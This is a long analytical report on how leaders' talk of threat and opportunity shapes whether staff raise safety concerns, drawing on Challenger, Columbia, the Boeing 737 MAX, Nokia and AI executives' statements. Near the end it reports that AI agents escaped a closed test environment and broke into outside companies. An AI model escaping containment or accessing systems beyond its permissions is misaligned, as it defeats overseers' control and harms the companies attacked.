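Staff may still infer the climate for reporting problems from such talk when they have no better evidence. If every message celebrates progress, a new employee could reasonably wonder whether anyone wants to hear about a problem. She would probably learn more from seeing an executive publicly welcome one inconvenient result than from a change of tone.

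### Winning attention for an issue

Raising a safety concern usually takes persuasion. A tester might notice a pattern, think it deserves ten days of work, and have to convince busy people to put that time into it. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford called this "issue selling" in *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993). They started by observing that top managers can attend to only a few issues at once, so middle managers compete for their attention.

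In Dutton and Ashford's account, a middle manager first decides whether to raise an issue, weighing the chance of success against the damage to her reputation if she fails. She then has to package it, which includes choosing what to call it and whether to tie it to issues that already interest the leadership. She also chooses whether to go alone or with allies, speak privately or in a meeting, and use formal or informal channels. The outcome affects both the issue and her standing, which in turn affects her chances with the next issue.

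Dutton and Ashford offered a theory without data, but later field research supported parts of it. Ashford and colleagues (1998) surveyed women managers about raising questions of equal treatment at work. Those who felt supported by the organization and had warm relationships with the people in charge thought they could raise such questions with less harm to their image and a better chance of success. Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (2001) collected 82 accounts of issue selling from managers at a hospital. The managers described presenting their issues like a business plan and tying them to goals the organization already valued, such as profitability.

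This field research compared tactics and circumstances, but did not test whether an issue gets further when presented as a threat or as an opportunity. The earlier evidence on threat bias and on real firms favours describing a hazard as a danger the company can contain, but it concerns issues managers already knew about. An employee who has to bring an issue to their attention also worries about becoming known for always bringing bad news.

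In a company whose leaders speak mostly of opportunity, an employee who reports a problem has a reason to use their language. Suppose the safety team finds that a model sometimes gives dangerous instructions in a rare language. The team could say, "This model could help someone kill people, and we want ten days to fix it," or, "Ten more days would make this the most reliable multilingual model on the market." The second version fits the way the leaders talk, and the head of sales may support it.

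It also changes what the executives think they are deciding. Reliability in a rare language is a product feature, so they will compare it with other features that might attract more customers. Someone can defeat the proposal by correctly pointing out that hardly anyone who speaks the language pays for the service, even though this has no bearing on the hazard. If the executives refuse, they may believe they turned down an improvement, and directors who later read the minutes won't find a warning either.

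In *Crafting Social Issues at Work* (2006), Scott Sonenshein found that employees who wanted to promote a social issue used more economic language and less moral language in public than their private views would suggest. This adjustment may be unnecessary. In *The Money or the Morals?* (2019), David Mayer and colleagues found that moral language could be the more effective way to promote a social issue when the speaker linked it to the organization's values or mission.

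Safety staff at companies that have publicly promised to develop AI safely therefore have a better option, which is to state the hazard plainly and quote the promise. But neither study concerned hazardous products or AI developers. An executive who believes that the company must lead in order to make AI safe can also quote the same mission in response to a request for delay.

### Careers, loyalty and the law

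When an experiment asks people how willing they would be to report a fault, they risk nothing by saying they would, because the superior they might anger is imaginary. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange showed how much this can matter in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012). An experimenter asked students to write a message persuading others to join a plainly unethical study. They could comply, refuse, or report the experimenter to an ethics committee. Of the 149 students who were actually in this situation, 9.4 percent reported him, whereas 64.5 percent of 138 other students who were given a description of it predicted that they would.

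Because of this gap, the ratings are not reliable forecasts of how many engineers would speak up. Role-play experiments may still be useful for comparing conditions, since a friendlier climate might raise both the predicted rate and the real one. The students in Amsterdam also had far less to lose than an engineer at a frontier AI developer, who may hold shares whose value depends on the next launch or need her employer's sponsorship to stay in the country. A framing effect that appears when reporting carries no risk could disappear when the stakes are this high. It could also grow, if an employee who is already nervous searches every message for hints about how the company will treat her.

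Loyalty is even harder to reproduce with strangers in a laboratory. An engineer who believes in her company's purpose may report a fault because she wants the company to live up to it, or keep quiet because she thinks a delay would help a less careful rival. A threat message about that rival would strengthen the motive to keep quiet among the people who care most about safety.

Employees also face legal pressures that none of these experiments included. A written warning can become evidence in a lawsuit, so a cautious company has a reason to prefer that concerns be raised in conversation, while an employee has a reason to want them in writing. Confidentiality agreements may leave employees unsure what they can tell outsiders. Employees can also watch what happens to the first colleague who raises a concern, whereas participants in most of these experiments chose once and never saw how the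 company responded.

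## What disaster investigations found about leaders' messages and ignored warnings

Experiments on reporting usually measure only whether participants say they would speak up. Investigators of real disasters can also trace what happened to a warning by reading emails and questioning the people who received it. Before both space shuttle accidents and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, staff with relevant expertise raised concerns, and managers trying to keep to a schedule decided how far to pass them on. At the phone maker Nokia, where the damage was commercial, people kept much of the bad news to themselves.

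### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. NASA relied on two rubber rings, called O-rings, to seal the joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, compared using a cold ring to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

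The day before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. The lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight had been 53°F, and that flight had come back with jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had passed the first one. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later heard testimony from both sides of the argument that followed.

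George Hardy, a deputy director at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice but would not launch against the company's wishes. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He admitted he might have asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April, but believed only the people with him in Florida had heard the question.

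Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they realized they weren't getting through. A senior vice president then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision without the engineers, much as the threat-rigidity thesis would predict. Thiokol then advised NASA to launch. Nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed.

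Lund later testified about why he changed his mind. He said Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly, but that evening he had found himself trying to prove that the booster would fail, and he couldn't.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Boisjoly could not put a number on his concern, and hot gas had also passed the first ring on a flight launched at 75°F. Neither his evidence that the launch would fail nor NASA's evidence that it was safe was conclusive. The 24 safe flights proved little, because a run of 24 would happen about 38 percent of the time even if every flight had a 1-in-25 chance of disaster.

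An executive can reverse the burden of proof without calling anything a threat. When the chief executive in the earlier example tells everyone to ask what is still delaying the release, the engineer with one odd result in forty runs has to show that the model is dangerous.

The objection also went no higher than Marshall. Late that night, Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered them a problem for his own level, and one that his team had resolved. Aldrich and three other senior officials testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objection. One of them, the launch director Gene Thomas, said that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

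The commission concluded that the decision-makers would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. That may be right, but by the time the officials described what they would have done, seven people had died. Bocchiaro's experiment showed that people often overestimate how readily they would act.

### Whether pressure or habit explains the launch

The commission found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice at Marshall's urging, against the views of their own engineers, to please a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the commission also charged that managers at both organizations knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, but failed to tell senior officials or act quickly.

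The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with a similar view but abandoned it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she traced the joint's history back to tests in the 1970s. Engineers and managers repeatedly found that the joint was not behaving as designed, studied the damage, decided it was within a safe margin, and carried on. Each safe return made further damage seem ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the people involved were mostly following NASA's rules, and the managers who asked Boisjoly for numbers were applying the standard they applied to every engineering argument.

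Some of the commission's own evidence supports her. NASA had listed the O-rings since 1982 as parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after inspectors found signs that a primary O-ring had failed, Mulloy restricted further launches, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Aldrich also discovered that the booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it had produced none of the anomaly reports that would have reached his office. Staff can follow a reporting procedure and still fail to report a danger if they have all agreed to treat it as normal.

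The commission's account implies that Hardy's and Mulloy's reactions that night changed Thiokol's advice. Vaughan's implies that a politer conversation might have ended the same way, because the managers had believed for years that the joint was safe enough. Thiokol's managers also differed on how much NASA's reaction had influenced them. Lund said that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed, while Jerald Mason, the vice president who told Lund to change hats, said that NASA's comments had made little difference to him.

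Vaughan thought the pressure had become so familiar that people no longer noticed they were trading safety for time. The accounts are therefore fairly compatible. Years of accepted damage can explain why the engineers had to prove their case, and pressure can explain why their own company abandoned it in half an hour. An AI developer could come to accept more risk in the same way if it releases a model that got around a restriction in one run out of forty, sees no harm, and then accepts two in forty from the next model.

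### Columbia and the missing photographs

On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit its left wing. According to NASA (2013), the piece was up to 27 inches long and struck the wing at more than 400 miles per hour. When Columbia returned to Earth on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and destroyed the shuttle, killing its crew of seven.

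NASA had once taken foam more seriously. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* describes how much the shuttle's designers worried about its heat shield, parts of which were so fragile that a light press of a thumbnail would mark them. But shuttles kept coming home with foam damage, which technicians repaired, and managers came to think of foam as a maintenance problem. The board's *History As Cause* (2003) treats the foam and the O-rings as examples of normalized deviance. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on a tenth of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

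NASA's leaders worried most about delay. They had promised to finish a main stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and they thought the agency's credibility with the White House and Congress depended on meeting that date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the schedule pressure as intense. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. If they had classed foam as a threat to safety, they might have had to ground later flights until engineers solved the problem.

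Engineers who saw the strike on film wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The board identified three separate requests for pictures, all unsuccessful, and at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage, Spaceflight Now reported. It also reported that transcripts show the mission managers never discussed the requests at their meetings. The managers unanimously accepted a hurried analysis that concluded the worst likely result was damage to a small area of heat-resistant tiles, which might need repair between flights. The analysts had used a computer model calibrated on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the piece that hit the wing.

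Columbia's engineers faced the same reversed burden of proof as Thiokol's. Managers wanted evidence that the damage was serious before they would ask for pictures, but the engineers needed pictures to get that evidence. One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email about this but never sent it. In it, he called the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, and mentioned the posters on which NASA told its staff to speak up if something wasn't safe.

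Rocha's silence is a reason not to judge an organization by its leaders' stated values. He knew NASA's official message well enough to quote it, but he had also seen managers turn down the pictures he wanted.

Linda Ham, who chaired the mission managers' meetings, said at one that there wasn't much anyone could do about foam damage during the flight. König and colleagues found that managers facing a loss did not release money when they felt little control, and Ham's remark suggests a similar reason for not pursuing the pictures. She may have been wrong about the lack of control, since the board later judged that another shuttle might have rescued the crew if NASA had learned of the damage early enough. Before the final report, the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, testified, according to Furniss, that bureaucracy had kept NASA from accepting a government mapping agency's offer of pictures, but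 that nobody knew whether they would have changed the outcome.

In *The Recovery Window* (2005), Amy Edmondson, Michael Roberto and colleagues used the Columbia shuttle disaster to study ambiguous threats, which are signs that may or may not mean harm is coming. An organization has limited time to respond to such a sign, and Columbia's managers had about two weeks. People tend to spend that time confirming what they already believe. Edmondson and colleagues recommended that leaders instead deliberately exaggerate an ambiguous threat, encourage disagreement, and run quick, cheap tests.

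This is an argument for threat framing when the threat is the hazard itself. Starting with an easy test also limits the time and effort wasted on false alarms. Columbia's managers could have asked for photographs, and the engineer with the odd result could run the same test another thousand times overnight.

### Boeing and the rival aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest official account of how Boeing developed the aircraft. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it from two dozen interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

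Boeing's leaders at first played down the competition from Airbus. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, an airliner with more efficient engines. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737 and would probably design a new aircraft instead. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August 2011, Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

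Boeing committed money quickly in response to the threat, but spent it on another version of an aircraft it had designed in the 1960s. Gilbert saw something similar at newspapers.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines extra. At a meeting in 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have meant more certification work and training. Managers rejected a backup method of calculating airspeed, which might have helped pilots spot a faulty sensor, partly because regulators might then have required simulator training. In 2017 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, told a colleague to hold firm against simulator training and promised to confront any regulator who tried to require it.

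Employees heard about the schedule in more cheerful terms. A clock in the conference room where senior managers reviewed the programme counted down to major milestones. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called it an "excitement generator" that reminded people they were doing something remarkable, but acknowledged that it was also about meeting the schedule. This turned the threat from a rival into an exciting deadline for staff, but changing the framing would not have given anyone more time to test MCAS.

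Several employees had evidence of the problems that later contributed to the crashes. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he found the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 another questioned whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. The committee concluded that Boeing had dismissed the concerns or dealt with them inadequately. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, about the simulator result, and the employee who raised concerns in 2016 did not report them to the FAA either.

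Some of the employees who knew of these problems were authorized representatives, paid by Boeing to check its work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, and more than 520 responded. Of these, 39 percent had felt undue pressure, four-fifths of them more than once, and 29 percent of all respondents worried about the consequences of reporting it. This is unusually direct evidence of pressure on the people responsible for finding faults, but the percentages don't show whether the pressure came from leaders' messages, deadlines or individual managers.

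The best-documented warning about the schedule came from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant that assembled the MAX. In June 2018 he emailed the head of the 737 programme that workers were exhausted and were getting around established procedures. He wrote that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He recommended a temporary halt, but Boeing did not slow production. The programme head replied the next morning that quality came first and schedule came after it, but Pierson waited more than five weeks for a meeting. At the meeting, Pierson said the military would stop work in such conditions. According to Pierson, the programme head answered that the military was not a profit-making organization.

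A researcher who had only the email reply would conclude that the manager put safety first. Employees could compare the reply with the production rate, which Boeing was raising from 47 aircraft a month to 52.

The committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described contributed to either crash, but his experience is evidence of how Boeing treated a warning.

Later official findings complicate the committee's argument that an implied message from management led Forkner to campaign against simulator training. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. The Department of Justice blamed two of Boeing's technical pilots for deceiving the FAA about MCAS and said that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

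Other findings are closer to Pierson's warning. In January 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that workers had not put back the bolts meant to secure it, and blamed Boeing for failing to give them the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow its procedure for removing parts. Boeing's leaders had been promising for years to put safety first, but a group of experts convened by the FAA reported in 2024 that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently, and that employees doubted whether they could report problems without retaliation.

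### Fear at Nokia

Nokia's experience suggests that a sense of threat does not always make a company careful. Nokia was the world's largest maker of mobile phones when Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and its top managers were afraid. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), by Timo Vuori and Quy Huy, draws on 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts to explain why Nokia declined so quickly between 2005 and 2010.

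Vuori and Huy found that Nokia's top managers feared competitors and shareholders, while its middle managers feared their superiors and peers. Top managers demanded new phones quickly, without fully revealing how serious the competition was. Middle managers hid or softened bad news because they had seen how some superiors reacted to it. As a result, top managers overestimated the quality of Nokia's software and neglected the slow work of developing a replacement for Symbian, its ageing operating system.

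Fear did make people at Nokia careful, but mostly about their own positions. In terms of the risk-taking theories, middle managers who promised impossible deadlines were choosing the safer option for themselves, but their promises put the company at greater risk.

Nokia's top managers told their staff little about the threat they felt and put pressure on middle managers instead, so the case does not cleanly test the effects of threat language. It is stronger evidence about superiors who react badly to bad news than about alarming memos, and it agrees with the software experiments in which people were more willing to report in a favourable climate. More openness about the iPhone might even have helped, by showing middle managers why their superiors needed accurate information.

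In February 2011, Nokia's next chief executive, Stephen Elop, sent staff an alarming memo in which he compared the company to a man on a burning oil platform who has to jump into freezing water. The same week, Nokia announced that it would adopt Microsoft's smartphone software. Its smartphone sales then collapsed, and in 2013 it agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. It is impossible to tell how much the memo contributed, because Elop changed the strategy within days of sending it.

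The interviews are also limited because people were explaining a famous failure after it happened. They may have remembered more fear than they felt, or found it easier to blame their superiors' tempers than their own decisions.

### The four cases compared

| Case | How leaders framed the situation | Object of the frame | Main warning | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Challenger** | Threat of a long delay | The launch schedule | Engineers advised against launching below 53°F. | Their own managers reversed the advice, and Marshall's managers did not tell the senior officials in charge of the launch. |
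| **Columbia** | Threat of missing a promised date | The space station schedule | Engineers asked for pictures of the wing. | The requests failed, and the mission managers never discussed them at their meetings. |
| **Boeing 737 MAX** | Threat from Airbus, and excitement about the new aircraft | The competitive position and the schedule | Employees questioned how MCAS would behave and how fast the factory was working. | Boeing dismissed the concerns or dealt with them inadequately. |
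| **Nokia** | Threat that top managers mostly kept to themselves | Rivals and shareholders | Middle managers knew that the software was weaker than top managers believed. | They withheld the bad news or softened it. |

In every case, leaders worried mainly about delay or competition. None presented a hazard in their own product as the main threat, so the cases offer no evidence on how staff respond to that message. But they count against the idea that a sense of threat makes a company careful, whatever the threat is.

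The investigations give little support to the opposite idea, that optimism makes companies reckless. Boeing's clock is the only clear example of opportunity language in the table, and it supported a schedule that competition had already made urgent. NASA's managers were reassured about foam and O-rings rather than excited by an opportunity. Research on framing may pay too little attention to reassurance, because a manager who thinks a problem is routine sees neither a threat nor an opportunity in it.

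### The companies that had no disaster

All four cases are well known because they ended badly. Investigators rarely examine a launch that went well, even if its managers ignored many warnings. When managers act on a warning, they may prevent the accident that would have made the warning well known.

NASA and Thiokol made a version of this mistake on the night before Challenger's launch. They compared flights on which the O-rings had suffered damage. Since damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, temperature seemed to make little difference. The commission later added the flights without damage:

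| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| **63°F or below** | 4 | 4 |
| **66°F or above** | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be only about 1 in 300. People could see this pattern only by counting the undamaged flights too.

A study of leaders' messages has to include successes for the same reason. Leaders at almost any company with a strong competitor probably tell their staff they are worried about it. Investigators would then find such messages before nearly every disaster and nearly every success, even if the messages had no effect. Airbus was competing for the same customers as Boeing, and the A320neo has had no crashes like the MAX's. A fair test would compare what the leaders of both companies told their engineers, and make the same comparison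 for many other pairs of rivals.

Overruled objections are also hard to judge in hindsight. Leverkuhn told the House committee that Boeing sometimes turned down proposed changes because of schedule or cost, or because the aircraft didn't need them. Every manufacturer has to turn down some proposals, and after a crash the few that would have mattered are easy to pick out. To judge whether Boeing's managers were unusually dismissive, investigators would need to know how often those managers rejected concerns that turned out to be unfounded, and how often managers at safer companies did the same.

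Disasters can still show that a failure is possible. The Challenger hearings established that an argument can last more than two hours without the next level of management hearing about it, and Columbia's engineers stayed quiet in an organization that told them to speak up. But these cases can't show how often such failures happen or how much a leader's choice of words affects the risk.

On 27 January 1986, the day before the Challenger accident, NASA's mission managers called off the launch because of strong crosswinds. They faced much the same schedule pressure on both days, so pressure alone can't explain why they stopped for the wind but not for the cold. NASA had a launch limit for crosswinds but none for the temperature of the joint. Mulloy said that one reason he didn't tell Aldrich about the argument over the O-rings was that no limit had been violated. The comparison covers only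 two days, and wind is easier to measure than the behaviour of a cold rubber ring. Even so, the written limit meant that the people who could stop the launch heard about the wind, whereas they would hear about the O-rings only if a manager decided to mention them.

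## What AI executives have said about risk, opportunity and rivals

Leaders in the four disasters never presented a hazard in their own product as the main threat, but the heads of the leading AI developers have done so in public for years. TIME reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At other times they have promised enormous benefits or warned about losing to rivals. These statements are evidence of the frames executives use, but they don't show how those frames affect decisions.

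### Ten statements and their objects

The table sorts ten statements by what the speaker presented as a threat or an opportunity. Six come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a collection of executives' remarks by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale technological risks. Another comes from *Built for broad benefit* (2026), an essay by Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

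| Speaker and occasion | Main point | Frame and object | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altman**, US Senate, May 2023 | Developers should need federal licences and face outside audits. | The technology as a threat | Future of Life Institute |
| **Sundar Pichai** (Google), Paris summit, February 2025 | "The biggest risk could be missing out." | Losing the technology's benefits as a threat | Future of Life Institute |
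| **Hassabis**, CBS, April 2025 | Racing is good for progress but could tempt some developers to cut corners on safety. | Competition as both | Television interview |
| **Altman**, US Senate, May 2025 | Requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. | Losing the country's lead as a threat | Future of Life Institute |
| **Altman**, *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | The change will feel "impressive but manageable". | The technology as an opportunity | Future of Life Institute |
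| **Mark Zuckerberg** (Meta), September 2025 | Misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but arriving late would be worse. | The competitive position as a threat | Podcast interview |
| **Mustafa Suleyman** (Microsoft), November 2025 | Advanced AI should serve people and stay within limits, and talk of a race is mistaken. | The technology as an opportunity | His essay on "humanist superintelligence" |
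| **Amodei**, *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Humanity will soon hold "almost unimaginable power" and may not be mature enough for it. | The technology as a threat | Future of Life Institute |
| **Elon Musk** (xAI), in court against Altman, spring 2026 | AI "could kill us all". | The technology as a threat | Future of Life Institute |
| **Altman and Pachocki**, June 2026 | AI resembles electricity, but the world may need to slow its development. | The technology as an opportunity, competition as a threat | Altman and Pachocki |

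In 2023 Altman warned the Senate about the dangers of AI and asked for more checks on developers, but in 2025 he warned that such checks might make the United States lose its lead. Counting alarmed words would not distinguish the two testimonies, because both warn of a threat.

Pichai and Zuckerberg each presented an opportunity as a threat by describing a gain as something they might lose. Zuckerberg gave a rough figure for what Meta could lose by spending too much but none for what it could lose by being late, so listeners could imagine the second loss as being any size. He compared only losses to Meta and left out harm to anyone else. But he was talking about investment, so his remark is not evidence that Meta would rush its safety tests.

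Altman and Pachocki's essay presents AI as having the three attributes of an opportunity in Dutton and Jackson's definitions. AI is good, a source of gain, and something people can steer. The essay describes competition in the opposite way, with commercial and national incentives that are "hard to escape". A reader could conclude that OpenAI controls its technology but not how fast it develops it.

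OpenAI expects AI to do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. This is one of the most worrying capabilities, but the essay argues that the company needs such systems to make enough progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman predicted widespread flourishing but warned of yet another danger, that a small group could end up holding the power.

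### A record of how leaders talk about catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute grades companies partly on how often, specifically and prominently their leaders discuss catastrophic outcomes. It counts blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements, but not technical papers or safety frameworks. The 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June.

The institute found that Anthropic had sharpened its warnings while weakening its promises. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Amodei warned that AI would "test who we are as a species" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). In a passage that Glenn Lockwood quotes, Amodei says AI is perhaps one or two years from building its own successors. The institute also reports that he puts the probability of catastrophe at about 25 percent. In February 2026, Anthropic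 replaced binding promises to pause with a policy that depends on what its competitors do.

Both fit Anthropic's stated worry about leaving the least careful companies to set the pace. An executive who sees less careful rivals as a threat can be frank about the technology's dangers and still promise less caution.

Amodei's earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), described how well AI could turn out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, treats the later essay as its sequel. A researcher who coded only one of Amodei's two essays would misjudge his view of AI. He seems to resemble the German chief executives who saw the European Union's enlargement as both good and bad, and whose firms acted more boldly than other firms.

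Altman's tone has changed more. In 2015 he said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and in early 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". By 2025 he was writing about a manageable transition. At a summit in India in 2026 he suggested that people would probably need superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to work out how to govern superintelligence.

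Statements about extreme risks also vary within the same company. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss these risks in interviews, while Google's do not. A Google DeepMind employee can hear one chief executive say that AI might be "terribly destructive" and another say that the biggest risk is missing out. Musk warns about extinction, but xAI's corporate communications don't. The previous edition of the institute's report found that Meta and its leaders rarely addressed extreme risks, and the 2026 edition found more emphasis on them after new leaders took over Meta's AI work.

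The institute concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were a poor guide to how those companies behave. The institute is not neutral, since one of its measures is whether a company endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement on superintelligence, but readers can check its quotations against the originals. A bigger problem for studying framing is that the institute collects remarks about extreme risk, so readers can't use its record to tell how much executives talk about catastrophe compared with customers.

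### What company documents mean by safety

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines official company documents rather than executives' remarks. The researchers searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "mitigation", and kept 75 relevant documents. Of these, 38 were blog-style updates, 28 were opinion or interpretive pieces, and 9 offered help or research. Two of the researchers developed a coding scheme on samples, and one then applied it to every document.

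The documents spread responsibility for safety across companies, users and governments, but seldom made clear who would be accountable for actual harm. They called for narrow, "surgical" regulation. They compared AI with nuclear power and aviation, which suggests that AI is seriously dangerous but that experts can manage it. OpenAI's charter also states that the company must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AI's effects on society, which makes the technology's danger a reason to stay ahead of rivals.

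De and colleagues also found that companies described safety as work that never ends. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and that it therefore releases systems gradually and learns from their use. This reasoning is sensible for faults that only appear among millions of users. But a manager could also use it to tell the engineer with one odd result in forty runs that the public release will show whether it matters.

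These documents describe a large possible loss that the company can partly control. A similar combination led managers to commit money in König and colleagues' study. Staff who believe the documents may find safety work worthwhile, but they may also overestimate the company's control.

De and colleagues interpret language and do not count how often each frame appears. They searched for words about safety and discarded marketing, so their collection can't show the balance between talk of hazards and talk of opportunities. The two often occur together. For example, they quote Altman telling Congress, as he asked it to regulate AI, that the benefits of OpenAI's tools so far "vastly outweigh the risks".

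### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, more than 1,100 employees of AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Unusually, staff and executives of rival companies used the same words to describe the threat.

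The statement asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", meaning ways to control how fast companies automate AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down. It argued that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Society might then need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and there is no way to slow everyone down together.

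akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list of signatories that a GitHub user saved on the first day, has 1,134 entries, of which 267 are anonymous. Anthropic employees account for 533 of them, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62. The programmer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an estimate that the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The estimate uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, and the Google DeepMind figure may be too high because some signatories work in other parts of Google. The list of signatories doesn't show whether the other employees disagreed with the letter, feared the consequences of signing or had not yet heard of it.

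Senior people were more likely to sign. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent.

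Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. He said this was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a podcast he said developers might have to slow down so society could strengthen its defences. Fourteen months earlier he had told senators an approval requirement would be disastrous. The two positions are compatible if he objects only to rules that slow American companies but not others, but in public he was again describing the technology as the main danger.

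Amodei also considered both threats. Willison reports that, before the statement appeared, Amodei had warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States.

The statement's wording caused a dispute about framing. It begins by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", and later mentions realizing AI's potential. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, objected that this wording presents a dangerous explosive as a good thing that needs a little extra care. He added that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would not start by praising the commute.

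Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was too soft but thought the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it let people with very different fears sign. If he is right, the statement may be milder than what many of its more than one thousand signatories believe. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, added a comment about a "deadly race".

### Why signatories thought no company could slow down alone

Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, regardless of what the other does, although each would prefer that both slow down. An agreement to slow down would need penalties, because each company would still gain by breaking it.

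The companies' own statements fit a different game, in which each would rather slow down if the others do too. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all expressed support for a slowdown or pause, but only if other well-resourced developers stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The obstacle is then mistrust, and a reliable way to check on rivals might be enough to overcome it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, similarly argued in his comment on the statement that coordination would become possible once people at every company, in China as well as the United States, knew that the others also wanted to slow down.

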